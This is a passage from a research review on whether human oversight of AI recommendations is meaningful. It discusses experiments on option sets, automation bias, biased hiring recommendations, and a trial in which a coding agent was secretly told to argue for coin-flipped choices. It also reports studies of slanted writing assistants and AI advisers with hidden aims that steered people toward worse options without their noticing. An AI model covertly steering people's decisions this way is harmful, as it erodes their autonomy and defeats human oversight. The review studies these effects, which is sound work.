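According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together make someone morally responsible, and the fourth makes their oversight useful. The manager who approves a bad plan to get her bonus, knowing exactly what it will do, is a poor overseer, but the decision to close the depot is still fully hers. The first three conditions therefore matter more than the fourth in determining whether a decision is the chooser's own.

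Ordinary working arrangements can undermine several conditions at once. Time pressure makes it harder to understand a plan and, in extreme cases, removes the chance to stop it. A rule meant to make people careful can also backfire. If the manager has to write a report whenever she overrules the assistant but not when she agrees with it, she may let a plan through because she can't easily justify her doubts about it.

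Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave people with expertise in computer science or psychology 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They knew enough to spot wrong marks and were allowed to look for them, but didn't have enough time to do so properly.

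Sterz and colleagues also distinguish real options from *pseudo-options*, which only seem to let a person influence the system. A stop button that isn't connected to anything is a pseudo-option, while one that would needlessly halt a whole production line is a real but unattractive option. So the manager who accepts the carrier's proposal of 80% because her only alternative is 20% has real options. As with guidance control, she can meet all four conditions without having a good option.

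### An adequate range of options

According to Penner's summary in *Taking Raz Seriously*, the philosopher Joseph Raz thought that people need an adequate number of significant options to be part-authors of their own lives. He thought they also need the mental capacity to run their lives and freedom from coercion and manipulation.

Raz imagined two people who both have options about what to do next. One is a man who has fallen into a pit with enough food to survive. He makes choices all day, such as when to eat and whether to scratch his ear, but none of them matters. The other is a woman on an island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her. Her choices matter enormously, but she can choose only what keeps her safe.

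Ten options may therefore offer less choice than two. Suppose the manager's ideal share for the outside carrier is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, and she always picks the offer closest to it. One assistant offers her the ten whole percentages from 71% to 80%, and another offers only 25% and 75%. She ends up an average of 27 points from her ideal with the ten options and 12.5 points with the two.

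Her judgment also makes less difference to the result when she has the ten options. She will pick 71% whenever her ideal is below 71.5%, so more than seven in ten managers would make the same choice, however low their ideals were. With the other assistant's two options, half of the managers would pick each one. But options can also be too far apart. If an assistant offered only 0% and 100%, she would end up an average of 25 points from her ideal, hardly closer than with the ten.

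Real plans don't lie on a single scale, but the same reasoning applies. Ten plans to close the smaller depot on ten different dates let the manager choose only the date. A plan to close the depot and a plan to charge for small orders let her choose whether her staff or her customers are worse off, and sensible managers could disagree about that. Some doctors say medical software lacks such alternatives. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study with physicians, takes its full title from the complaint that the AI "only shows me one road".

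Raz was writing about whole lives, and one narrow choice at work does not make a life less autonomous. But his point that the number of options is a poor measure of choice still applies here.

Tracking, however, is hardest to apply to the most significant choices. Raz pointed out that two good options may not be exactly equal even when neither is better than the other. His example was a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that such choices are common and that theories of meaningful human control have overlooked them. A system that has to recommend one career can respond to every relevant reason and still have no basis for its recommendation. It could give each reason a numerical weight and add up the weights, but the precision would be artificial.

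Kozlovski worries that people who see good reasons on both sides may feel unable to contest the system's answer. He offers no data on how often this happens, but the worry is plausible. The manager can reject a recommendation if she finds a mistake in it. If both plans are reasonable, she has no mistake to object to, so the assistant's recommendation can settle the matter. Ruth Chang, another philosopher, argues that people shape who they are in such choices by committing themselves to one side. Someone who lets a recommendation decide them may give up the choices that were most clearly hers to make, even if she never chooses badly.

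### Feeling responsible with two options

People may not notice when their options are inadequate. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how the number of options affects how responsible people feel. They had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten 40-second videos of the drone in flight. Thirty seconds into each video, something went wrong, such as a low battery, strong wind or an obstacle ahead. When the video ended, six actions appeared: fly higher, lower, left or right, land immediately, or land at a particular place. The person had seven seconds to choose.

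A simulated AI system left all six actions selectable for some participants and greyed out all but four, two or one for others. In each of the first nine rounds, exactly one action would save the drone, and the AI always left that action selectable. In the tenth round, every action led to a crash, so that every participant had at least one crash to judge. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that they had been responsible for the crash.

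People who could select only one action felt less responsible than people who could select from two, four or six, and those three groups did not clearly differ from one another. People with one action also felt less knowledgeable about the crash and less sure that they had caused it, but they did not hold the system's developer more responsible.

Accuracy followed the same pattern. People with one action saved the drone more often than the rest because the only button they could press was the right one. Overall, people with two actions were not clearly more accurate than people with six. A round-by-round analysis of the same experiment in *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) qualifies this slightly. In the first round, people with six actions were about 15 percentage points less accurate than people with two, but the gap had almost closed by the ninth.

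The 2024 paper also found that people with a single action felt less autonomous than the others, and that the difference grew over the rounds. Among people with at least two actions, those who felt more autonomous saved the drone more often. Feeling in control may have helped them concentrate, or their success may have made them feel in control.

People with one selectable action could also decline to act. They did so in only about 3% of their decisions, and people in the other groups did so even less often, probably because declining could not save the drone. Being able to refuse did not make people feel fully responsible when refusing was useless, so their feeling of responsibility was sensitive to one real limit on control.

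But the feeling did not differ between two options and six, and designers could exploit this. If an assistant offered the manager only its depot plan, she might feel that she was rubber-stamping it. If it added a second plan that no sensible manager would pick, she might feel as responsible as if she had compared six good ones. Her company would then have someone who willingly answers for the closure, although the second plan gave her no more real control over it. Faas and colleagues raise this risk themselves. They agree with Sterz and colleagues that pseudo-choices should not satisfy laws that require human oversight, such as the EU's AI Act.

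In the last round of the experiment, no action could save the drone. People with six buttons therefore had no more influence over whether it crashed than people with one, yet they felt more responsible. This comes close to showing the problem, but they couldn't have known that the crash was unavoidable when they chose, and their choices had mattered in the nine earlier rounds.

When people had two or four selectable actions, the researchers kept the wrong answers that participants in an earlier study had picked most often, so the alternatives were tempting. The experiment did not test an obviously useless second option, which people might see through. Each group had only about 70 people, so the lack of a clear difference between two and six options does not prove that there is none.

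Before the final crash, people with one action had almost always saved the drone, whereas many of the others had already crashed it through their own mistakes. That may have taught them to blame themselves, regardless of how many buttons they had. The simulation also used people who probably had little experience of drones and faced no consequences if one crashed. A manager who knows her depots and may lose her job over a closure might examine a token alternative more carefully.

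### Decisions that shape a life

Even real and varied options may not be enough for the largest decisions. Ji uses "opting" to mean facing a life-changing step as one's own, and calls the false appearance of doing so the *illusion of opting*. Ji adapts two further terms from Ullmann-Margalit. In *converting*, something pushes a person into a new outlook before she can question it. In *drifting*, she takes a series of small steps without realising that they commit her to a path that is hard to leave.

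One of Ji's cases is a security guard in Guangdong, China, who wrote poems between twelve-hour shifts. A chatbot praised his work for months, then told him it had negotiated a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan advance and named a place to meet the agent. Neither the contract nor the agent existed. The man printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office to demand an explanation.

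The chatbot gave the guard false information, so we don't need a new theory to explain his case. Drifting is harder to detect because every statement the chatbot makes may be true. Suppose a student asks an assistant each term which courses best fit her marks, and takes its advice. After three years she is qualified for accountancy and little else. She selected every course, often from a long list, but never asked herself whether she wanted to be an accountant. Even if she is satisfied with the result, she may still have drifted, because Ji distinguishes drifting from opting by how a person enters a future, not by how well it turns out.

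Ji argues that predictions can hide what is at stake in such decisions. An assistant can estimate the student's chance of finding a job, but not what it will be like to become the person who does that job, or whether she will still want the same things by then. Ji wants AI systems to disclose the limits of their predictions and which alternatives they make less visible. Ji also wants institutions to give people second chances when an AI-recommended path fails, especially people with little money or few trusted advisers, who are least able to recover. Ji argues about what could go wrong and what people deserve, but does not measure how often AI systems make people drift.

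### Whether the conditions are too demanding

A sceptic could reply that hardly any decisions meet these standards. People drifted into careers long before chatbots existed. They sign mortgages they have not read, and managers approve consultants' plans because they want to go home. If we accept these as their decisions, it seems unfair to say the furniture manager's decision was not hers because a machine wrote the plans. Philosophy does little to answer this objection. Wall argues in *Autonomy and Options* that an adequate set of options is much more demanding than people usually suppose, and that there is no plausible case for providing everyone in a society with one.

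Sterz and colleagues offer a partial answer by treating effectiveness as a matter of degree. They call people effective when they are effective enough for the situation. Tapping a suggested reply to a message requires only a few seconds and a rough idea of what the reply says. Closing a depot requires much more time and understanding, and choosing a career requires more still. Ji's standard is the highest, but it applies to only a few decisions in a lifetime.

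This makes the view more reasonable but less definite. Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough in a given case, so somebody has to decide. A company that wants quick approvals has an interest in setting the standard low.

It is often easier to compare the choice with what would have happened otherwise. The manager could ask whether she understood the closure better or worse than if a consultant had proposed it, and whether she had more or fewer good alternatives. The comparison may favour the AI, because an assistant that explains three different plans can leave her with more control than a consultant who presents only one. On the fourth view, therefore, options are not suspect merely because an AI generated them.

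The conditions of a choice can't establish by themselves that a manager used the control she had. Two managers may have the same free afternoon, the same knowledge of the depots and the same right to refuse. If one checks which customers would lose their next-day deliveries and the other just clicks on the plan marked "recommended", only the first has clearly used her control.

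## Do people know how far an AI settled their decision?

A manager who checks an AI's recommended plan and one who accepts it without checking may later give the same account of their decision, and both may believe it. To tell whether an account is accurate, we need to know what the manager would have done if the AI had recommended a different plan. We can't observe that for a single manager, but researchers can give the same decision to many people, randomly vary which option the AI recommends, and compare what people choose with what they later say about their choice.

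In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin did this with 50 professional analysts. Anthropic, which makes the AI agent they used, published the trial in October 2026. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) notes that people usually assume experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter, such as what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence.

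### The task and the coin flips

The analysts all practised causal inference, estimating what effect something had rather than what merely happened alongside it. Their data were synthetic and described a fictional farming cooperative called Greenfields. The cooperative subsidised an advisory service for its members, about 40% of whom had enrolled. Its board had to choose between extending the service to every farm and closing it. Before extending it, the board wanted to see productivity rise by about 3% to 4%, but it had not defined productivity.

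Each analyst therefore had to make four choices to reach an estimate. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces the options. The last column of the table shows the share of analysts who took the side their agent favoured, as reported by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026).

| Choice | One option | The other option | Took the agent's side |
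|---|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield for each unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | Every farm counts equally | Farms count by how much they produce | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Difference-in-differences | Adjusted comparison of levels | 82% |
| Which farms to assess | Enrolled farms only | The full membership | 81% |

A competent analyst could defend either option in each row. For instance, advice to use more fertiliser might raise the yield per hectare but lower the yield per dollar, and which of these matters depends on the cooperative's aims.

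The two methods deal differently with the possibility that better-run farms were more likely to enrol. *Difference-in-differences* compares the change in output on enrolled farms with the change on other farms over the same period. This removes any fixed advantage the enrolled farms had, but the estimate is biased if their output was already growing faster. The other method compares output levels directly and adjusts for recorded differences between the farms, so its estimate is biased if an important difference was never recorded.

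An estimate for enrolled farms shows only what the service did for those farms. An estimate for the full membership is closer to what the board wants to know, but it requires assumptions about farms that never tried the service.

The choice of weights alone could reverse the recommendation. Suppose the service raises output by 1% on a farm that grows 900 tonnes and by 9% on a farm that grows 100 tonnes. The average gain is 5% if the farms are weighted equally, and the board should extend the service, but only 1.8% if they are weighted by production, and the board should close it. 新智元 reports that each of the four choices in the trial could move the estimate by several percentage points.

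The analysts worked with Claude Code in a browser-based code editor. For each analyst, a virtual coin flip determined which option the agent would favour in each choice, and a fifth flip determined which final recommendation it would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to treat these preferences as its own views, to raise each one when the analysis reached that point, and to make the strongest case the data allowed. It was not to lie, invent data or hide unwelcome results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly went against it. The analysts did not know that the agent had these preferences.

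### How much the agent's lean mattered

On the four analytical choices, the analysts took the option their agent favoured 86% of the time. Coin flips had decided which option the agent favoured, so analysts relying only on their own judgment should have matched it about 50% of the time, even if they all preferred the same option. Without the coin flips, the 86% would have been hard to interpret, because competent analysts and a competent agent might often agree for good reasons.

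Averaged over the four choices, analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to take an option when the agent leaned towards it than when the agent leaned towards the alternative (the flip rate; 95% confidence interval 60 to 83 points). Even the low end of that interval is more than twice the 27-point average that Jachimowicz and colleagues found for defaults in yes-or-no decisions, though an hour of argument from an agent is a much stronger intervention than a pre-ticked box.

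Most analysts had not expressed a view before they heard the agent's, but in 38 cases an analyst had already taken a side. When the agent then argued for the other option, 60% switched, compared with 6% when the agent agreed with them. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the effect of the agent's disagreement at 53 percentage points. The sample is too small for a precise figure, but an effect this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

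One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. The agent wrote the code, then argued for a different option on two of the choices. Despite having prepared, the analyst did not defend their own view and replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation."

The agent's lean had a smaller and less certain direct effect on the final recommendation. When the agent favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured closing it. Analysts could also recommend a one-year trial. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 percentage points (*p* = 0.069). If the lean had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time, just above the 5% that researchers usually accept. Herdağdelen's team also estimates that the lean made analysts 23 points more likely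 to recommend something that conflicted with their own estimate, but that result is even less certain.

The analysts may have had little left to decide by then. Once they had an estimate, they mainly had to check whether it reached 3% to 4%, and the agent had already influenced the choices that produced it. In an unplanned analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues used the four earlier coin flips alone to predict whether analysts would recommend extending or closing the service. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An analyst could therefore write the last page with no pressure from the agent and still make the recommendation that the earlier flips favoured. The series of questions that led the furniture manager away from her favourite plan raised the same problem, except that the analysts had usually agreed to every step.

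### What the analysts said afterwards

After finishing, the analysts filled in a questionnaire without access to their conversations with the agent. They recalled most of their choices accurately, unlike people in choice blindness experiments, who often accept an option they had rejected. But it is unclear whether the analysts knew why they had made those choices.

When asked whether the final recommendation was more theirs or the agent's, 52% of the analysts said it was more theirs, including 35% who considered it mostly or entirely their own. The analysts also explained each of their choices between two options, and 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

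Analysts who followed the agent on all four choices were about as confident in the recommendation as those who departed from it at least once. Their average ratings were 71 and 73, on a scale from 0 (no better than a coin flip) to 100 (willing to stake their professional reputation on it). The German technology site KIberblick reports in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) that nobody suspected that someone had assigned the agent its views.

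Not all of these figures show that the analysts were unaware of the agent's influence. The ownership question was about the recommendation, on which the agent's direct effect was uncertain. An analyst who remembered comparing the estimate with the board's threshold and then writing the recommendation had some reason to call it their own. Also, 48% did not say it was more theirs than the agent's.

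The 15% figure is also weaker evidence than it looks. The questionnaire asked analysts why they had chosen an option, and people normally answer that question by giving a reason rather than naming whoever suggested the option. Some of the analysts who never mentioned the agent would probably have acknowledged its influence if asked directly.

But a reader of those answers could not have told that the agent was involved. Turner takes this as a reason to doubt that asking people how much they relied on AI shows the full extent of its influence. A company that kept the answers as a record of its analysts' judgment would mostly have a record of the agent's arguments.

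### Persuasion, indifference and deference

The agent was honest and gave real reasons, so the analysts may have found its arguments good. If so, their explanations were accurate, because they were repeating arguments that had convinced them, as people do after reading a good textbook.

The agent would have argued just as hard for the other side. Suppose it convinces an analyst that yield per hectare is better because farmers record their costs carelessly. If the coin had landed the other way, it might have convinced the same analyst that yield per dollar is better because the cooperative is spending money. Either way, the analyst responds to a real reason, but the coin determines which one. The analyst could then correctly say "I chose this because costs are unreliable", but would be wrong to claim they would have chosen it whatever the agent said. According to KIberblick, the agent rarely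 explained why a competent analyst might take the other option.

Another possibility is that the analysts didn't mind which option they used. Both were defensible, so taking the agent's was a sensible way to save effort and lost them little. This probably explains part of the result. It fits badly with the cases in which people gave up a view they had already taken, although they may have held some of those views weakly. Indifference also matters less for the board, because an analyst who doesn't care how to weight the farms may still care whether a service survives, and the weighting can change that.

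The remaining explanation is that people deferred without considering the choice much. KIberblick reports that in 39% of the decisions the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, though some of them may have been silently persuaded. Deference was also easy to miss because in 77% of the decisions the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position, and many analysts probably had no opinion yet. Unlike someone who changes her mind, a person who adopts the first view she hears has no earlier opinion to compare it with, so she has no sign that she was influenced.

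KIberblick compares this to *anchoring*, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. People who see a number before making an estimate tend to estimate close to it. Professional experience doesn't reliably help people notice this effect. The Transmitter recounts a study in which researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the listed price influenced their valuations as heavily as the students'. The students admitted the influence, while the estate agents largely denied it and credited the property's features and their own judgment.

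Analysts' expertise didn't clearly protect them from the agent's influence either. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), from another Chinese outlet, IT之家, reports that neither research experience, self-rated expertise, education nor trust in AI reliably reduced that influence. With only 50 people, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference between experts and novices, so it doesn't show that expertise offers no protection.

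Herdağdelen and colleagues don't choose between these readings. They write that participants let the agent settle most of the analysis "[w]hether they were persuaded or went along". The difference matters less to what people know than it might seem. To recognize the agent's influence, a persuaded analyst, an indifferent one and a deferential one would all have needed to know what they would have done with a different agent, and none of them had worked with one. The researchers could detect the influence only by comparing analysts whose coins had landed differently.

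### Limits of the trial

The trial had one task, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to farming. They had passed a test on causal inference, and 90% rated themselves proficient or expert, but just under a third had worked in analysis for two years or less, so 新智元 overstates their expertise by calling them top experts. The cooperative was fictional, so they had nothing at stake. An analyst who has advised the same farmers for a decade, and has to face them afterwards, would presumably hold firmer views on what counts as productivity.

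Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan publicly, but only after 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from looking at the data and then choosing the analysis that gives the most impressive result, and registering late weakens that protection. Late registration is unlikely to have created the 72-point effect, which hardly depends on the choice of analysis. It would be a more serious concern for the borderline results, but the researchers reported those as uncertain. The 82% prediction deserves more caution because they had not planned that analysis.

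The agent's instructions are a bigger obstacle to generalizing the result. An ordinary coding agent isn't secretly told to argue for one side, but it still tends to favor certain options. When the researchers ran the agent without assigned leans, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. An ordinary agent might present its choices less forcefully, and the trial doesn't show how many analysts would then follow them.

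The trial also didn't compare the agent with a human adviser. A confident senior colleague arguing for a randomly chosen method might have swayed the analysts just as much. If so, the result would apply to advice in general, and the AI would be distinctive because so many people consult the same one. IT之家 reports the researchers' warning that teams sharing a model with consistent preferences could produce a false consensus. If ten teams analysed the same service and all found that it worked, a board would reasonably treat this as much stronger evidence than one report, but one model may have made the same four choices for all ten teams. The researchers extend the warning to AI safety research, where people may use an AI's help to judge whether AI systems are safe.

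### The analysts who worked without the agent

Another 11 analysts did the task without AI. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those who used the agent. Reviewers who did not know which analyses had involved the agent found serious flaws in method or code in six of the 11 done without it (55%) and three of the 50 done with it (6%).

Chance would very rarely produce a gap that large. But the coin flips did not determine who worked alone. According to 新智元, these 11 people had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill, habits or how seriously they took the task. Eleven people are also too few to show how often analysts in general make such mistakes. The comparison suggests that the agent helped, but it can't reliably show how much.

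If the benefit is real, an analyst who drops the agent to keep control of the choices risks getting the code wrong. The two results also show why ordinary checking would miss the agent's influence. A reviewer can find a bug or a calculation that doesn't match the method. But weighting farms by production isn't a mistake, so a reviewer who looks only for errors would pass an analysis that does so, and would also pass one that made the opposite choice. As Turner points out, an analysis can look sound while depending on judgment calls that its author barely considered. KIberblick reports that Herdağdelen and colleagues see a problem here for organisations, which treat a signature on a recommendation as evidence of independent judgment.

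### Claiming authorship without feeling it

The analysts' silence about the agent could mean they had forgotten its part, or they remembered and saw no reason to mention it. Research on AI-written text provides evidence of both.

Draxler and colleagues, in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2024), studied people who used an AI system to produce short personal texts, in experiments with 30 and 96 participants. The participants generally did not feel that they owned or had written the AI-generated texts, but when they had to name an author publicly, they tended to name themselves rather than the AI. They did much the same when they believed that their ghostwriter was human, and the gap between what they felt and what they declared was even larger. The habit therefore seems to be older than AI, and people who put their names on a chatbot's text may be following an ordinary convention about ghostwriting.

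This is nearly the reverse of an illusion of authorship, because the participants claimed more authorship in public than they privately believed they had. A company that counts how often its employees credit an AI will therefore be measuring their habits of giving credit as much as their memory of what the AI did. The result also gives some support to the charitable reading of the analysts' answers, though the analysts were explaining a choice rather than signing a text.

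People's private feelings are no better a measure of their control. Draxler and colleagues found that people felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text, and that personalising the text made no difference. *Vibe Interventions* (Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite with small apps. Its 300 participants each named a goal, such as walking more or reducing screen time, and most received an app that an AI had generated for that goal. Some of these apps also drew on the person's interests, and some people could ask for changes in plain language.

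People whose app drew on their interests felt more ownership of it, and rated it as more personally built, than people whose app drew only on their goal. Letting people revise the app had no detectable effect. Among those who could revise it, people who asked for more changes reported less ownership and satisfaction. But people with a disappointing app had more reason to keep changing it, and many had trouble putting what they wanted into words, so this result doesn't show that making changes reduces ownership.

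The two studies used different products and measured ownership in different ways, so they don't refute each other. Together, they suggest that a feeling of ownership can come from shaping something or from recognising oneself in it. An assistant that has read years of the furniture manager's emails could write a plan full of her phrases and usual concerns, and the plan might feel like hers before she had decided anything.

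### Forgetting where an idea came from

Even an honest person can credit an AI only if she remembers what it contributed. Zindulka and colleagues tested people's memory of this in *The AI Memory Gap* (2025). They had 184 people come up with ideas and then develop them in writing, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, they asked the participants which ideas and which texts they had produced with AI.

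Participants were less accurate when they had used AI, and least accurate when they had used the chatbot for either the idea or the text but not both. People usually work with option sets in this mixed way. The manager picks the assistant's plan and then writes to head office about it in her own words, or she thinks of a plan and has the assistant write it up. In both cases she will remember working on it, but may not remember which part she did.

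The analysts filled in their questionnaire straight after the task, but real organisations often ask how someone reached a decision only months later, when it has gone wrong. If the results carry over, those later accounts will be less accurate than the analysts'. A manager may misremember the assistant's idea as her own, or blame the assistant for an idea that was hers.

Even with a perfect memory or a complete log of the conversation, the manager would know only what the assistant had suggested, not whether she would have accepted whatever it suggested.

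### Opinions that change during writing

The agent in the analysts' trial argued openly, but writing assistants that only suggest the next few words can influence people too. In 2023 Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others received suggestions from a language model that the researchers had set up to favour one side. People with an opinionated assistant were about twice as likely as the others to argue for its side. The opinions they stated in a survey afterwards had also moved in that direction. Most did not notice that the suggestions were slanted or that they had been influenced.

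That experiment used an early model, and few people have settled views on whether social media is good for society. Williams-Ceci and colleagues have since run two more experiments, with 2,582 people in all, on political subjects including the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most were again unaware of both the slant and its effect.

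The suggestions may have changed people's views partly by giving them new arguments, as a newspaper article might, but this can't explain the whole effect. When Williams-Ceci and colleagues showed some participants similar content as a fixed text, it had less influence than suggestions offered during writing. People may come to believe what they have written partly because they wrote it, much as the Swedish voters seem to have inferred their views from an altered questionnaire.

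The researchers also warned some people, either before or after they wrote, that the assistant was biased. Neither warning reduced the effect. This suggests that people may not correct for an AI's influence even when they know about it. A person who knows that an assistant favours one side still doesn't know how far it has shifted her view, so she can't easily tell how much to correct. She may also think the warning is meant for more gullible people.

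These experiments measured attitudes, and people can shift a little on a survey scale without deciding anything differently. The experiments are therefore better evidence that influence can go unnoticed than that it settles decisions. The analysts' trial is stronger evidence about decisions because its participants had to choose.

### Users who are satisfied

People who can't observe an AI's influence directly may also fail to notice that its advice serves them badly. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which participants mostly didn't notice. The 233 participants rated four options for each of several everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to respond to criticism at work. The researchers had designed one option to be the best. Participants then consulted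 an AI adviser and rated the options again.

Some advisers had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option, and some of those also used established techniques of influence. Both kinds made people more likely to prefer the worse option, by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. Among participants who consulted an adviser about money, 87% called it helpful if it had only the hidden aim and 79% if it also used the techniques, compared with 97.5% if it had no hidden aim. A company that tracked only satisfaction scores could wrongly attribute these slightly lower ratings to an awkward tone.

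Real conversations show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Anthropic researchers and academic colleagues used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for exchanges that could lead a user to hold false beliefs about reality, adopt value judgments that were not authentically their own, or act against their own values. For instance, a user might ask Claude to judge a partner's behaviour and write a reply, then appear to send the reply unchanged. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, and were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle than in most others.

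When users rated these conversations, they gave a thumbs-up more often than they did for ordinary ones. But a rating measures whether a user was pleased, not whether they thought the decision was theirs, and only a minority of users leave one. The classifiers also assessed only the *potential* for harm, using the text alone, without information about what the user valued or did next. Some of these users may have wanted a script, used it knowingly and had good reason to be grateful.

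The pattern changed when a later message suggested that the user had acted. Users who had adopted the AI's value judgments or sent its words gave lower ratings than usual, and some wrote that they should have trusted their own intuition. But users who had taken on false beliefs still rated the conversations highly, even after they appeared to have acted on those beliefs. A friend offended by a message replies within the hour, which gives the sender a reason to ask whose words they were. The furniture manager may wait a year for figures on the depot, and she won't learn from them how the other plans would have turned out.

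## Do people reject the AI's option when it is a bad one?

Someone who nearly always takes an AI's advice may still be in control if most of the advice is good and she rejects the bad advice. Her *follow rate*, the share of decisions in which she takes the option the AI favours, doesn't show whether she rejects the bad advice. Suppose two reviewers each accept 95% of the same 2,000 proposals, of which 100 are flawed.

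| Reviewer | Flawed proposals rejected | Sound proposals rejected | Flawed proposals that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90 of 100 | 10 of 1,900 | 10 |
| Careless | 5 of 100 | 95 of 1,900 | 95 |

A careful reviewer's judgment determines which proposals go ahead, but a careless reviewer who rejects one in twenty at random could have the same follow rate. The follow rate is more informative when we know how many proposals are flawed. If 200 were flawed, a reviewer who rejected only 100 proposals would let at least half of the flawed ones through.

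Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had participants without a software background supervise a simulated AI assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assistant's tasks, and seven went further, such as reading private messages or adding $12 of travel insurance. The 34 people who had to approve every action allowed 94% of the necessary ones and 40% of the others. They distinguished between the two kinds, but still let through almost three unrequested actions each, on average. Some of these may have been welcome, since 30 of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, while only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

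Another group in the experiment first set rules for types of action, mostly telling the assistant to ask each time. The share of unrequested actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who reviewed each action individually, but they felt about as much in control.

People did worse in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment in which the AI's advice was right 75% of the time. Participants rejected 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice. About two-thirds of the advice they rejected was therefore right, which is not much better than the three-quarters expected if they had rejected advice at random. More detailed displays changed how often people followed the AI but did not help them tell right advice from wrong.

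### Hiring with a biased AI

Employers often count on a person to catch an AI's mistakes. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), researcher Kyra Wilson cites a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested what this review achieves when the AI favours applicants of one race in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025).

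The researchers recruited participants online in the United States and analysed data from 528 of them. In each of four rounds, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés, and then chose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, and two were men who were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The researchers indicated this through names and affiliations on the résumés, such as treasurer of an Asian student union. These four were about equally qualified. The fifth lacked the qualifications, and the AI never recommended him. Participants who avoided him had to pick two men from one group and one from the other.

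The first round had no AI. In the other three, which came in random order, a simulated AI made unbiased, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations. A severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. To set the moderate bias, the researchers measured how strongly three real language models preferred white candidates, then used that level of bias for some participants and reversed its direction for others.

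The table shows the results for well-paid professional jobs, such as nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst.

| AI's recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants chose mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Even-handed | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
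| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias towards non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants' choices matched the moderate bias almost exactly and fell about 10 points short of the severe bias. Reversing the severe bias changed the chance of a mostly white shortlist by 81 percentage points, slightly more than the 72-point effect of the agent's lean in Anthropic's trial with analysts. The results were similar for low-paid jobs, such as housekeeper and usher.

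Practice or tiredness is unlikely to explain the result of the comparison with the no-AI round, even though that round always came first. The even-handed round came at a random point among the later three and gave almost the same result.

It is less clear that participants failed to reject a bad option, because the four candidates were equally qualified and no single choice among them was a mistake. Someone in a hurry could take the AI's picks without ending up with weaker candidates. The harm comes from bias repeated across many shortlists. A recruiter who sees one shortlist with two white men and one Black man can't tell from it whether the AI is biased. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, conclude that people can't adequately identify and correct such bias. The experiment supports this for moderate bias, but severe bias was easier to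 see, and participants may have noticed it without caring enough to resist.

In an exploratory analysis, people who called the AI's recommendations poor still followed them to a large extent, so noticing the problem may not have protected them. People who called the recommendations unimportant barely changed their choices when a severe bias matched common stereotypes, but changed them by about 49 points when the bias went against those stereotypes. They may have recognised only the kind of bias they expected.

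The participants were not making real hiring decisions, and some paid little attention. The researchers discarded 345 of 2,300 rounds because participants had picked the unqualified man. A recruiter who has to work with the people she hires might read résumés more closely, but she may also have hundreds of them.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medicine offers a clearer test because researchers usually know the right answer. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research on aviation and describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. The radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious each of 50 mammograms looked, and they saw suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The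 first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

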